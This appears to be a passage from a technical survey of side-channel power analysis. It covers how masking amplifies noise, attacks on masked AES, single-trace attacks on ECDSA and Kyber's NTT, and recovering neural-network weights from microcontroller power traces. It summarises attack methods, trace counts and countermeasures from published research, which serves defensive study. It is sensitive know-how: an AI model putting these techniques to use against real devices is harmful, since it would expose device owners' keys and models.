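### How masking amplifies noise

Unlike an attacker with probes, one with a power trace gets some leakage from every share, but all of it is noisy. Masking works against this attacker only because the noise in the separate measurements builds up when the attacker combines them.

The effect is easy to calculate when each share is a single bit and the attacker measures every share with the same SNR. For an unmasked bit, the correlation ρ satisfies ρ² = SNR/(1 + SNR), as before. If the attacker multiplies the measurements of n shares, the correlation between the product and the secret falls to ρⁿ. The number of traces is then roughly

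c/ρ²ⁿ = c · (1 + 1/SNR)ⁿ

where c is a small constant.

| SNR of each share | One share (no masking) | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101c | 10,201c | about 1,030,000c |
| 0.1 | 11c | 121c | 1,331c |
| 1 | 2c | 4c | 8c |
| 10 | 1.1c | 1.21c | 1.33c |

At an SNR of 0.1, each extra share multiplies the number of traces the attacker needs by 11. The chip's work grows only with the square of the number of shares, so the designer gains far more than with random delays, where the attacker's effort and the running time grow at about the same rate. At an SNR of 10, three shares raise the number of traces by only about a fifth, because the attacker can read each share almost without error and XOR the readings.

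Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that the number of traces an attacker needs must grow exponentially with the number of shares. If a secret bit is split into n shares, and each share leaks with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an attacker needs at least σⁿ · α⁴ traces to tell 0 from 1 with success probability α. This bound is cautious, since the product attack above needs closer to σ²ⁿ traces. It also covers only leakage from the shares themselves, whereas a real chip computes with them and leaks at every step.

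In 2013, Prouff and Rivain's *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* extended the result to a complete masked cipher. It showed that one run of a cipher with masking order d leaks at most ω⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ bits of information about its key and plaintext, where ω measures the noise. The proof assumes that the chip has a leak-free component for replacing a value's shares with fresh ones, and such a component is hard to build.

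*Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) showed that a circuit secure against probes is also secure against noisy measurements of all its wires, provided there is enough noise. A designer can therefore prove security in the simpler probing model and then check that the chip is noisy enough. Unlike the earlier proof, this one requires no leak-free parts and lets the attacker choose the messages the chip processes instead of assuming they are random.

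To make that check practical, Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, restated the noise condition in terms of mutual information (MI), the average number of bits a measurement reveals about a share. The number of traces grows roughly as c/MIⁿ. They also relate MI to the SNR:

MI ≤ ½ · log₂(1 + SNR)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, a share leaks at most about 0.07 bits, so each extra share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by about 15. The correlation formula gives a similar factor, 11, but mutual information also applies to leakage that doesn't follow a simple model.

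### How the shares recombine

All these results assume that each measurement depends on only one share, which is often untrue on real chips. Suppose a program loads the share 1011 into a register that still holds the other share, 1101. The bits that flip are 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110, which is the secret. If the chip leaks the Hamming distance, the power at that moment depends on the secret's Hamming weight, and ordinary CPA works as if there were no mask.

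A programmer can prevent this by clearing the register first. But a processor also has internal buffers that the program doesn't control, and two shares may pass through the same buffer one after the other. *A tale of resilience* points out that the techniques processors use to run faster can recombine shares, and that such effects severely reduce masking's theoretical security.

When masking fails in hardware, the usual cause is glitches. The inputs of a gate arrive at slightly different times, so its output may flip back and forth before it settles, and each flip draws power. If z arrives late at the masked AND above, the gates may briefly carry a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ without the random bit, which the order of the brackets is meant to prevent. A proof that covers only the final value on each wire misses this leak.

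Masking can still protect a value when some of its shares recombine. If two of three shares recombine in one measurement, the attacker still has to combine that measurement with one of the third share. The recombined signal may also be so faint that the attacker needs a great many traces to use it. Duc, Faust and Standaert argue that masking can still improve security when the shares leak slightly together, even though the formal guarantee no longer applies.

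The masks also have to be random. If a chip used the same mask in every run, the masked value would always differ from the secret in the same bits, and the attacker could guess the mask along with the key. Even a slight bias weakens the protection. If a mask bit is 1 in 60% of runs instead of half, the masked bit has a correlation of magnitude 0.2 with the secret bit. An attacker who ignores the mask then needs only 25 times as many traces as against an unmasked chip. That factor stays the same however noisy the chip is, so the bias removes the exponential gain.

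### Attacks on masked ciphers

To test what happens when there is too little noise, Bronchain and Standaert attacked masked software on two common 32-bit microcontrollers, the ARM Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3. The software implemented two ciphers, AES and the newer Clyde, which needs fewer AND operations. It kept each share in a separate register because earlier work had found that shares side by side in one register can recombine through glitches.

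The attackers tried to read every share as accurately as possible instead of looking for recombined shares. They first recorded 100,000 profiling traces with known masks and a known key, and used up to 3,000 moments in the trace to learn how each share leaks. For every trace from the target, they calculated how probable each value of each share was, eight bits at a time, and combined these into probabilities for the unmasked values. Finally, they used belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between values linked by an equation, to check the estimates against the equations of the cipher.

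An attack counted as a success if the key was typically among the 2³² most likely candidates, which a single processor core can test in less than two minutes.

| Target | 3 shares | 4 shares | 5 shares | 6 shares | 8 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES on Cortex-M0 | 2 traces | 3 | – | 9 | – |
| AES on Cortex-M3 | 60 | about 300 | about 2,000 | – | – |
| Clyde on Cortex-M0 | 50 | 120 | – | 1,100 | 12,000 |

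The figure of 2,000 is an extrapolation, because the computer ran out of memory beyond 1,060 traces. With 1,060 traces, about 2⁴⁴ candidates remained, which would take one core four days to test.

The number of traces an attack needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, as the theory predicts, but each extra share multiplies it by only about 1.7 for AES on the Cortex-M0, 3 for Clyde and 6 for AES on the Cortex-M3. Bronchain and Standaert extrapolate that an attack on AES with 32 shares on the Cortex-M0 would need no more than 2²⁴ traces, or about 17 million. On the Cortex-M3, an attack on AES with 16 shares would need about 2⁴⁰. Both implementations would be very slow, since each AND takes 1,024 products with 32 shares and 256 with 16.

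Most of the noise on these chips came from other bits in the same register, not from the electronics. The AES software often used a share in several multiplications, each time next to different bits, so the attacker could average much of this noise away. On the Cortex-M3, a share that took part in three multiplications leaked about 6 of its 8 bits. Five such shares still reveal (6/8)⁵, or about 24%, of the secret byte.

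One remedy is to replace the shares with fresh ones before each multiplication, so the attacker cannot average across multiplications. Each share then leaks about 2.5 bits, and all three multiplications together give the attacker less than 1% of the byte. However, Bronchain and Standaert estimated that this would only double the number of traces needed to attack the whole cipher, because most values in the S-box are not used in several multiplications.

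The AES software did recombine shares to some extent. A leakage test on the three-share version found a signal that depended on only two of the shares. Attacking that signal would have needed more than 1,000 traces, while reading all three shares directly took two traces. On a chip with little noise, fixing every recombination may therefore add almost no protection.

These attackers had the advantages of knowing the code, modifying the circuit boards to get clean measurements, and profiling the same chip that they later attacked. Profiling a different chip need not weaken the attack much. With the best pair among ten Cortex-M0 chips, the attack kept 90% of the information about each share, so it would need only about twice as many traces against eight shares. It is harder to do without knowing the masks during profiling, which Bronchain and Standaert describe as critical to their attack.

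Neural networks can sometimes learn to combine the shares without being given the masks. In *MicroPower*, Reichling, Evans and colleagues trained a network to predict an S-box output from traces of a first-order masked AES on an 8-bit chip. They trained it on 50,000 traces labelled using the known key, and it then recovered a key byte from 321 traces of the same device. In *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis*, Karayalcin, Krček and Picek (2025) analysed the internals of attack networks and recovered the secret masks from what the networks had learned.

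Reichling and colleagues also attacked a better-protected AES on a 32-bit chip. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had published the software to encourage research on countermeasures. *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) describes how the software multiplies each secret by one random number, adds another, and shuffles its operations. Using a larger network trained to predict the masks as well as the S-box outputs, Reichling and colleagues recovered all 16 key bytes from 519 traces. They mainly aimed to shrink such networks, and the attack succeeded after they removed 92% of this one's parameters.

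Both of these attacks were profiled. *Cross-Algorithm Deep Learning-based Non-Profiled Side-Channel Attacks Exploiting Symmetric Leakage* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need no profiling device, tested on masked versions of AES and two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and ASCON, on a Cortex-M4 with high noise. Attacks on the nonlinear operations, the usual target, failed for all three ciphers. Even with all the available traces, the correct candidate ranked between 27th and 70th on average.

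The next attack targeted the outputs of linear operations, such as the step that XORs the key with the data. Attackers usually avoid these because similar guesses give similar predictions, and a guess with every bit wrong gives a correlation as strong as the right one but negative. A new way of scoring the guesses dealt with this ambiguity and recovered the key every time, with 8,000 traces for AES, 8,500 for PRESENT and 16,000 for ASCON. The masking of the core operations had held, but the key leaked from simpler operations outside the core.

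### Why designers combine masking with random timing

Masking only amplifies existing noise, and random timing can add some. Prouff and Rivain treat hiding, which includes random timing, as one way to reach the noise level their proof requires. Suppose the operation on each share can fall at any of ten positions, independently of the others. If an attacker sums over the positions on a noisy chip, random timing multiplies the number of traces needed by about 10 without masking and by about 10³, or 1,000, with three shares.

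Bronchain and Standaert estimated how much hiding their chips would need to withstand an attack using 2⁶⁴ traces. If hiding cut the information from each share to a tenth, AES would still need 16 shares on the Cortex-M0 and 11 on the Cortex-M3. Cutting it to a hundredth would lower this to eight and seven shares respectively, and cutting it to a thousandth would lower it to about six. Few hiding methods achieve such reductions on a chip with little noise. The random delays that Durvaux and colleagues removed almost perfectly would hardly reduce the information at all.

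The two defences also work together in practice. Fresh masks change the shares even when the input stays the same, so an attacker cannot reduce the noise by repeating an encryption and averaging the traces. To combine the shares, the attacker must also find the right moment for each one within the same trace. If each of two shares can be at any of ten positions, there are 100 pairs of moments to consider.

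The exponential gain disappears if all the shares of a value move together, because an attacker who finds one share has found them all. Earlier designs that combined masking with shuffling had this problem. They shuffled the processing order of whole values, so shuffling helped by the same factor regardless of the number of shares. Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues (2021), in *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*, proposed shuffling the individual shares instead, which makes the benefit of shuffling grow exponentially with the number of shares.

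Shuffling takes time that the designer could use for masking with more shares. Azouaoui and colleagues found that combining shuffling with masking is most worthwhile when random numbers are slow to generate and the cipher has many independent operations to shuffle. Otherwise they recommend masking alone.

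## How can one trace reveal a key in protected cryptographic code?

CPA combines many traces of the same secret. Some secrets exist for only one run of the computation, so an attacker gets a single trace of each.

### Secrets that change at every run

ECDSA, a common signature scheme that uses elliptic curves, depends on such a secret. The signer has a long-term private key d and draws a new random number k, the nonce, for each message. The chip then performs a scalar multiplication, which means adding a public point G on the curve to itself k times. The x-coordinate of the result gives a number r, and the signature consists of r and

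s = k⁻¹ · (h + r · d) mod n

where h is a hash of the message and n is a public prime. Only d and k are secret, so anyone who learns k can calculate the private key:

d = r⁻¹ · (s · k − h) mod n

Suppose n = 11, h = 5, r = 3, d = 7 and k = 4. The inverse of 4 is 3, because 4 · 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. So s = 3 · (5 + 21) = 78, which is also 1 modulo 11. An attacker who has read k = 4 from a trace calculates 4 · (1 · 4 − 5) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the value of d. In practice n has about 256 bits, but the calculation is just as easy.

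The attacker may not need a whole nonce. Hesse, Krahmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Little LESS Secure*, point out that ECDSA becomes completely insecure once a few bits of the nonce leak. Given a few nonce bits from each of many signatures, a lattice attack can recover the private key by searching a grid of points in many dimensions for an unusually short vector.

Designers can also make a long-term secret look different in every run. In scalar blinding, the chip replaces a secret k with k + m · n, where m is a fresh random number. The result doesn't change, because adding G to itself n times gives the curve's equivalent of zero. Blinding and masking both prevent an attacker from averaging over many runs. They help much less against someone who can read a whole blinded number, or all the shares of a masked one, from a single trace. The blinded number works as well as the original, and the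 chip has to process all the shares in the same run.

### Horizontal attacks

Simple RSA programs do an extra multiplication for each secret bit that is 1, which can reveal the key in a single trace. To raise a number c to the secret power 13, or 1101 in binary, the program starts with c, squares and multiplies to get c³, squares to get c⁶, then squares and multiplies to get c¹³. If squaring and multiplying look different in the trace, the attacker can read the exponent directly. Scalar multiplication on an elliptic curve has the same weakness, with doubling in place of squaring and addition in place of multiplication.

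Programmers responded by making every step the same. The Montgomery ladder, for example, keeps two points and performs one addition and one doubling for every bit. The bit only determines which point is doubled, and many programs select that point by either swapping the two or leaving them in place. But the power draw differs slightly depending on whether the points are swapped.

A horizontal attack splits one trace into pieces, one for each key bit, and compares them with each other, much as CPA compares traces. An attacker with a training device can learn beforehand what a swap looks like. Without a training device, the attacker can sort the pieces into two groups by similarity and then test which group stands for 1.

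*Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) tested its neural network on a public dataset of about 6,000 traces of an unprotected ladder, each already cut into 255 aligned pieces. The network got 99.57% of the swaps right, about the same as an earlier network built for this task. At that rate, a trace contains about one wrong bit on average, which an attacker can find by flipping bits and checking the result against public values.

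Blinding makes the scalar longer but doesn't remove the repeated steps. Bursztein and colleagues cite an attack that used no training labels and recovered 90% of the bits of scalars blinded with 32 or 64 random bits. At that rate, about 26 bits of a 256-bit number would be wrong. There are about 2¹¹⁸ ways to choose 26 bits out of 256, too many to try, so the attacker also needs a good idea of which bits are doubtful.

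Small irregularities in the arithmetic can also reveal the key. The software library micro-ecc reduces a number modulo a prime only when certain conditions hold. In *Unveiling ECC Vulnerabilities*, Battistello, Bertoni and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to recognise the resulting pattern of operations in an ECDSA trace, and so recovered bits of the nonce. *Side-Channel Analysis with Deep Learning* describes a convolutional network that recovered the secret scalar of EdDSA, another signature scheme, from a single run on a 32-bit microcontroller.

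Horizontal attacks can work even when the chip doesn't process the secret bit by bit. Frodo, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, multiplies a public matrix by small secret numbers. Each secret number is multiplied by many public ones in the same run, so an attacker can test guesses across these multiplications as CPA does across traces. Bos, Friedberger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Single Trace Power Analysis of Frodo*, studied such attacks on software. Akın, Talayhan and Öztürk (2026), in *Single-Trace Power Analysis of LESS Key Generation*, proposed a profiled horizontal attack on LESS, a candidate for a new signature standard.

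### Combining uncertain guesses

CPA and ordinary template attacks recover a key piece by piece, so they can use only values that depend on one small piece, such as a byte. AES mixes its bytes so quickly that most of the values it computes depend on far more than one byte of the key.

Earlier researchers wrote the whole cipher as a system of equations, added these measured values, and gave the system to a general-purpose solver. This could recover an AES key from one trace, but the solver needed definite values, and a single wrong one could ruin the attack. *Soft Analytical Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Gérard and Standaert, 2014) avoided this problem by keeping every measurement as a list of probabilities.

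Suppose a chip computes two 2-bit numbers, x and y, where y = x + 1 and the chip drops any carry. The measurement of x suggests that it has a single 1 bit, so 1 (01) and 2 (10) are equally likely. The measurement of y weakly suggests two 1 bits, which would make it 3 (11). Each value of x goes with exactly one value of y, so the attacker can multiply the two probabilities for each pair and rescale the products to add up to 1.

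| x | Probability from measuring x | Matching y | Probability from measuring y | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 3% |

The first measurement couldn't distinguish 1 from 2, and the second gave the right value of y a probability of only 60%. Together they make x = 2 four times as likely as any other value.

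Belief propagation does the same across all the equations of a cipher. Evidence weakens when it passes through an equation with three values. For example, if bit a is 0 with probability 0.9 and bit b with probability 0.8, then a XOR b is 0 with probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. The algorithm combines this with what the trace shows about the XOR and passes the updated probabilities on, usually over many rounds. If the equations form a loop, evidence can return to where it started and be counted twice, so the probabilities are only approximate, though usually good enough.

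Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues described AES with about 1,200 equations and variables and tested the attack on simulated traces of an 8-bit chip. With little noise, one trace was enough to reveal the key. With more noise, the attack needed 8 to 16 times fewer traces than a template attack. The attack took about a second of computing per trace and could work even if the attacker didn't know the message.

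These simulations assumed the attacker knew the source code and had profiled every value the program computed. They included no countermeasures, whereas Bronchain and Standaert later attacked masked software.

### Lattice encryption and the limits of masking

Soft-analytical attacks work particularly well against lattice-based cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Their earlier versions were called Kyber and Dilithium.

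These schemes multiply polynomials, which the chip stores as lists of 256 numbers. To do this quickly, they use the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform that works with whole numbers modulo q. The NTT consists of small steps called butterflies. Each butterfly takes two numbers a and b and a known constant ζ, and computes a + ζb and a − ζb. With q = 17, a = 3, b = 5 and ζ = 4, the results are 6 and 0. A full transform of 256 numbers takes 1,024 butterflies, so the attacker gets many measurements related by simple equations.

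The first single-trace attack on the NTT appeared in 2017 and targeted decryption on a 32-bit microcontroller. Each number in the transform had 7,681 possible values, or about 12.9 bits of uncertainty. Measuring the chip's radiation during a multiplication reduced this to about 7 bits on average. The chip's division instruction helped the attackers because it took longer for larger numbers. Belief propagation then identified almost all the numbers in the parts of the transform that the attackers analysed. They needed only 192 numbers from one layer, because combining these with the public key left a lattice problem that one processor core could solve in about 45 seconds.

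The attack recovered the key in every experiment on measured data, but the attackers assembled the trace of a decryption from recordings of individual operations instead of recording complete decryptions. These included 100 recordings of each of the 983,168 possible multiplications. The profiling and attack recordings also came from the same chip, so the conditions were more favourable than in a real attack.

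Masking offered little protection. The NTT is linear, so a masked program splits the key into two arithmetic shares and transforms each separately. Both transforms happen in the same run, so the attacker can recover the numbers in each and add them. If the attack on one transform succeeds with probability p, the attack on both succeeds with probability p². For example, a 90% success rate without masking would become 81% with it.

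In simulations where the trace showed Hamming weights plus noise, the attack on unmasked code succeeded more than 90% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20). Masking has little noise to amplify at that level.

Multiplying the data by a secret random factor didn't help much either. The attackers could try all 7,680 possible factors, or the roughly 59 million pairs if each share had its own, in less than a minute.

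Pessl and Primas (2019), in *More Practical Single-Trace Attacks on the Number Theoretic Transform*, brought the attack closer to real software. They attacked an optimised, constant-time version of Kyber with only 213 templates, where the earlier attack had needed close to a million. They targeted encryption instead of decryption, so the attack recovered the symmetric key sent in one exchange but not the recipient's long-term key.

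A 2021 attack by Hamburg and colleagues recovered the long-term key from Kyber. *Adapting Belief Propagation to Counter Shuffling of NTTs* (Hermelink, Streit and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The attacker sends the device a ciphertext constructed to make most of the inputs to one transform zero. This leaves fewer unknowns, so belief propagation tolerates more noise. The attack worked with a single trace up to a noise standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the version of Kyber, and using several traces raised this limit to as much as 2.7. Standard masking doesn't stop this attack.

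### Shuffling the butterflies

Belief propagation requires the attacker to know which measurement belongs to which value, and shuffling hides this. Ravi and colleagues proposed several versions of shuffling for the NTT. Fine shuffling randomly swaps the inputs of each butterfly, while coarse shuffling randomises the order of the butterflies within a layer of the transform or a block of that layer. Either stops the unmodified attack of Hamburg and colleagues.

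Hermelink and colleagues adapted the attack to fine shuffling by adding the probability of each swap to the network of equations. Suppose the measurements show that the two inputs of a butterfly are 3 and 5 but not which is which. If other equations suggest that the first input is 3, the attacker can infer that the chip probably did not swap them. A layer of 128 butterflies allows 2¹²⁸ combinations of swaps, but the attacker can work out each swap separately, as CPA recovers an AES key byte by byte.

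Coarse shuffling is harder to undo because the attacker has to find where each value went. But the chip stores every value at the end of one layer and loads it again in the next. If the measurements of a store and a load suggest the same value, the two probably belong together, so the attacker can match them and reconstruct the order.

In simulations, these methods weakened shuffling and broke it when there was little noise. Hermelink and colleagues still consider the defences powerful, but warn that they could create a false sense of security.

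Shuffling the NTT is also slow, so designers have looked for faster defences. *Virtually Free Randomisations of NTT in RLWE Cryptosystem* studies random changes to the transform that add no polynomial operations, such as randomising the constants in the butterflies. *Efficient SPA Countermeasures using Redundant Number Representation with Application to ML-KEM* (Nagpal, Hadzic and colleagues, 2025) instead varies how the chip represents each number.

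ML-KEM calculates modulo 3,329, so 5, 3,334, 6,663 and 9,992 all represent the same number. Their Hamming weights are 2, 5, 6 and 5. If the chip chooses among such forms at random, the Hamming weight no longer follows directly from the secret number. Small negative numbers leak especially badly without this defence, because their many 1s in two's complement reveal the sign.

The defence works best when q is small compared with the largest number that fits in a machine word, which leaves room for many forms. With 16-bit words, it removes almost all the information in the Hamming weight for q up to 256, but only some of it for q = 3,329. That partial removal was still enough to defeat the attack of Hamburg and colleagues, both in simulation and on a Cortex-M4. The forward transform took 62.8% longer than the reference version, while the inverse transform, which the attack on decryption targets,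 took no longer.

### Attacks on key generation and signing

A device generates each key only once, so an attack on key generation has to work with one trace. In *Avengers assemble! Supervised learning meets lattice reduction*, Fouque, Marion and colleagues (2025) attacked the part of Kyber that draws the small random numbers making up the secret. They trained classifiers to recognise these numbers in a power trace and to identify which answers were certain to be right.

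In the best cases, the attack recovered up to 68% of the secret numbers without error. The public key provides linear equations that link the secret numbers, so ordinary elimination found the rest in a few seconds. When fewer numbers were certain, finding the rest depended more on a lattice attack. With a limit of 18 hours per key, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on average across Kyber's three security levels.

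Single-trace attacks have worked somewhat less well against ML-DSA. In one attack on Dilithium software running on a Cortex-M4, a neural network trained on one device recovered the main secret vector from a single trace of another device 9% of the time. The attack assumed that the attacker already knew another part of the private key. With several traces, the success rate approached 100%.

### Reading elliptic-curve keys from raw traces

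Bursztein and colleagues tested several levels of protection on the same type of chip, so their elliptic-curve experiments show more directly how masking affects these attacks. The chip had a hardware accelerator that always took the same time for a scalar multiplication, and the simplest version had no other protection.

The version with additive masking drew a random 256-bit number r, multiplied G by k − r and by r, and added the two results. Multiplicative masking divided k by a random 128-bit number and used the quotient and remainder. For example, dividing 100 by 7 splits it into 14 · 7 + 2. The fourth version combined both methods. Researchers had generally considered random numbers of these lengths safe.

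The network took in the entire raw trace and estimated one byte of k. The attackers trained it on one chip and tested it on another.

| Protection | Measurements per trace | Training traces | First byte correct | First four bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time only | 1.6 million | 57,344 | 100% | – |
| Additive masking | 5 million | 194,544 | 78.8% | 94.8% |
| Multiplicative masking | 10 million | 122,880 | 66.2% | 96.4% |
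| Both | 17.5 million | 122,880 | 8.6% | 71.9% |

A blind guess is right 0.4% of the time for a byte and 6.25% for four bits. Without masking, the network recovered the first, middle and last bytes from every test trace. With multiplicative masking, it did no better than chance on the middle byte.

During training, the network also had to predict the masks, and it learned to do this before it began to predict the key byte correctly. When Bursztein and colleagues withheld the masks, accuracy on the first byte fell from 78.8% to chance level for additive masking and from 66.2% to 22.8% for multiplicative masking. Masking therefore helped considerably against attackers who could not see the masks on their own training device.

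Bursztein and colleagues thought their network could not recover the whole nonce from one trace of the masked versions, so they used a lattice attack, which needs the first four bits of the nonce from about 80 signatures. The minimum would be 64, since a 256-bit key contains as much information as 64 groups of four bits. Nearly all 80 predictions have to be right. At 94.8% accuracy, 80 predictions chosen at random would all be right only about 1.4% of the time.

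The attackers therefore favoured the network's most confident predictions. From a pool of about 7,800 traces, they recovered the private key for all three masked versions, usually within minutes. For the version with both kinds of masking, they also had to discard the most confident 10% or so of predictions, because some of these were wrong and would have ruined most attempts.

*Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer* (Gohr, Laus and Leander, 2026) goes further with the same data, presenting a method that recovers complete 256-bit shares from single raw traces with high accuracy on all four datasets. With additive masking, an attacker who recovers both shares from a trace can add them to get the nonce, and a single nonce reveals the private key.

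The main improvement is that the network has less to learn. A scalar multiplication repeats nearly the same step hundreds of times, so a network that has to predict the 137th bit must both recognise the leakage and identify which repetition it came from. Gohr and colleagues separated these tasks by having the network mark each place in the trace where a bit seems to leak, and a simple program then read the marked bits in order. They trained the network with a method that needs the correct sequence of bits but not their positions in the trace.

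This also makes the attack much less sensitive to alignment. Bursztein and colleagues started every recording at a signal from the chip that marked the first multiplication, but did no further alignment. Gohr and colleagues' method worked almost as well after they rotated traces by up to 61% of their length. Their network also worked on other shares and datasets with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Training took minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 150 hours for the earlier network on the most strongly protected version.

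A rotation is an easier test for the attack than random delays, because it preserves the spacing between steps. An attack that reads the bits in order should in principle also tolerate uneven gaps, but dummy steps that look just like real ones would be a greater obstacle, because they would insert false bits into the sequence.

### Noise, parallel hardware and missing training devices

Most of these attacks depend on low noise. The earlier solver-based attacks on AES needed a signal-to-noise ratio above about 4 to succeed with one trace. When the secret changes every run, the attacker can't make up for noise by recording more traces and can only combine more measurements from the same trace.

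Hardware that processes many values at once gives an attacker less leakage to combine and adds noise. Bursztein and colleagues also tested their network on two protected AES circuits from a public competition, both on reconfigurable chips. The best competitors had needed 290,000 traces for one and 901,000 for the other. With the same numbers of traces, the network detected leakage but left roughly 2⁷⁰ to 2⁹⁰ possible keys. By contrast, for masked AES software on an 8-bit chip, it correctly identified a key-dependent byte from a single trace 96% of the time.

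Dedicated hardware isn't always parallel enough to help protect the key. On the elliptic-curve accelerator, for example, a scalar multiplication takes a long time and processes the secret in order.

It is less clear how well such attacks work on phones. Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues note in *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) that recent research had covered only smartphones from before 2019, and that smartphone chips have since become more complex.

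Attackers without a training device usually need more traces. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* reports that ordinary CPA took about 40 traces to recover a key from unprotected software. They also have more trouble finding the leakage. According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), deep-learning attacks without profiling generally assume that the attacker can already narrow a trace of more than 100,000 points down to fewer than 5,000.

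Heavy masking does not always prevent a single-trace attack. Hesse, Land and colleagues (2026), in *t-Probing (In-)Security*, attacked a routine that draws random polynomials with a fixed number of non-zero coefficients, which some post-quantum schemes require. The routine had tenth-order masking, with at least eleven shares, and a proof of security in the probing model. The attack needed only one trace and no labelled training data. The proof carries over to power traces only if the measurements are noisy enough.

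## How are weights recovered from inference, and is one trace ever enough?

A network's weights are the same in every inference, unlike a signature nonce, which is used for only one run. An attacker who has the device can therefore record many traces and combine them, as almost every published attack on weights does. Researchers developed these attacks on networks without countermeasures.

### One weight at a time

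In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used correlation power analysis (CPA) to recover weights from an 8-bit microcontroller. They fed the network known inputs and targeted the moment when the chip stores the product of an input and a weight. They modelled the leakage as the Hamming weight of that product.

To avoid testing every 32-bit pattern, Batina and colleagues considered only weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. When a chip multiplies two floating-point numbers, it combines the signs by XOR, adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions, with only an occasional carry from the fraction into the exponent. They could therefore look for the fraction first and the sign and exponent afterwards. Leaving out the sign reduced the search to 500 candidates. With 1,000 traces, they could identify the right fraction, and the sign and exponent then narrowed the choice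 to one weight.

In one test, the attack searched only for the seven leading bits of the fraction and got 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error this small may not affect how well the copied network works. On a 32-bit chip, the ARM Cortex-M3, the attack needed about twice as many traces.

Many programs never store a product on its own, because a multiply-accumulate (MAC) step adds it directly to the running sum. The attacker must then recover a neuron's weights in order, as *Double Strike* (2026) describes, and a mistake in one weight carries over to the next. Suppose the first weight is 5, but the attacker recovers it as 6. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the second weight is w, the attacker expects the second running sum to be 12 + 3w, but it is 10 + 3w. The inputs change from run to run, so no value of w can offset the mistake in every trace.

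A wrong weight makes its neuron's output wrong, and that output is an input to every neuron in the next layer. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) call this the snowball effect in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*. Very small errors do less harm. In simulations with 16-bit numbers, Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount. A few steps later, rounding had made more than 80% of the running sums identical to the correct ones.

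Once the attacker has recovered all the weights in a layer, they can calculate its outputs and use them as known inputs to the next. Each trace covers the whole inference, so the attacker can use the same traces for every weight. Batina and colleagues therefore expected the work to grow only in proportion to the size of the network. However, Qaiss and colleagues later found in simulations that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of layers.

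According to Joud and colleagues, the attack by Batina and colleagues copied two trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, with accuracy differing from the originals by only 0.01% and 0.36%. But Joud and colleagues also point out that the work ignores biases and doesn't explain in detail how to get from one weight to a complete deep network. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack, with any number of traces, that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device.

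### Recovering all 32 bits

A precision of 0.01 leaves most of a 32-bit weight's fraction unknown. Joud and colleagues tried to recover the complete value, on a faster chip (a Cortex-M7) whose package they did not open. They refined their estimate of each weight step by step, and they report errors as small as the rounding error of the number format. Each of their traces is an average over 50 inferences, which reduces noise. They did not claim to recover a complete network, partly because they had no solution for the biases.

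In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) replaced CPA with a template attack on one weight, the first in a small network on a Cortex-M4. To build the templates, they recorded 50,000 traces while the chip ran 500 different sets of random weights. The templates describe how the power depends on the number of 1 bits in the product, so an attacker can use them for any weight.

The search has three stages. The attacker first tests 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2, comparing only the sign, the exponent and the top eight fraction bits of each predicted product. Ignoring the lower bits keeps candidates that are close to the weight but not exact. The second stage searches more finely around the six best candidates, with 14 fraction bits. The last stage compares up to 22,550 exact patterns using all 32 bits.

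| Traces from the target | 38 | 73 | 138 | 171 | 263 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that recovered all 32 bits | 64% | 88% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

Values such as a half or a quarter of the true weight were harder to rule out than the numbers closest to it. In one sequence of traces, the true weight, 1.43, ranked above its 1,024 closest neighbours after seven traces, but it took 446 to rank above every candidate. The halves and quarters kept scoring well because halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the fraction bits of the products stay the same.

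The conditions favoured the attacker. A signal from the chip marked the start of each inference, so the traces needed no alignment, and the profiling and attack traces came from the same board. The chip also multiplied in software, which takes many clock cycles, so the product affected the power consumption at several well-separated moments. Joud and colleagues' chip had a floating-point unit that multiplies in one cycle, which probably gives an attacker fewer such moments. Fillo and colleagues did not attack any other weight. In deeper layers, the attacker would not choose the input and would first have to recover the earlier layers.

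Running time can also reveal weights. Joud and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a desktop-class processor that takes extra cycles to calculate with numbers extremely close to zero. The attackers used these delays to precisely recover the weights and biases of a four-layer network. A processor setting that rounds such numbers to zero may be enough to stop the attack.

### Graphics processors

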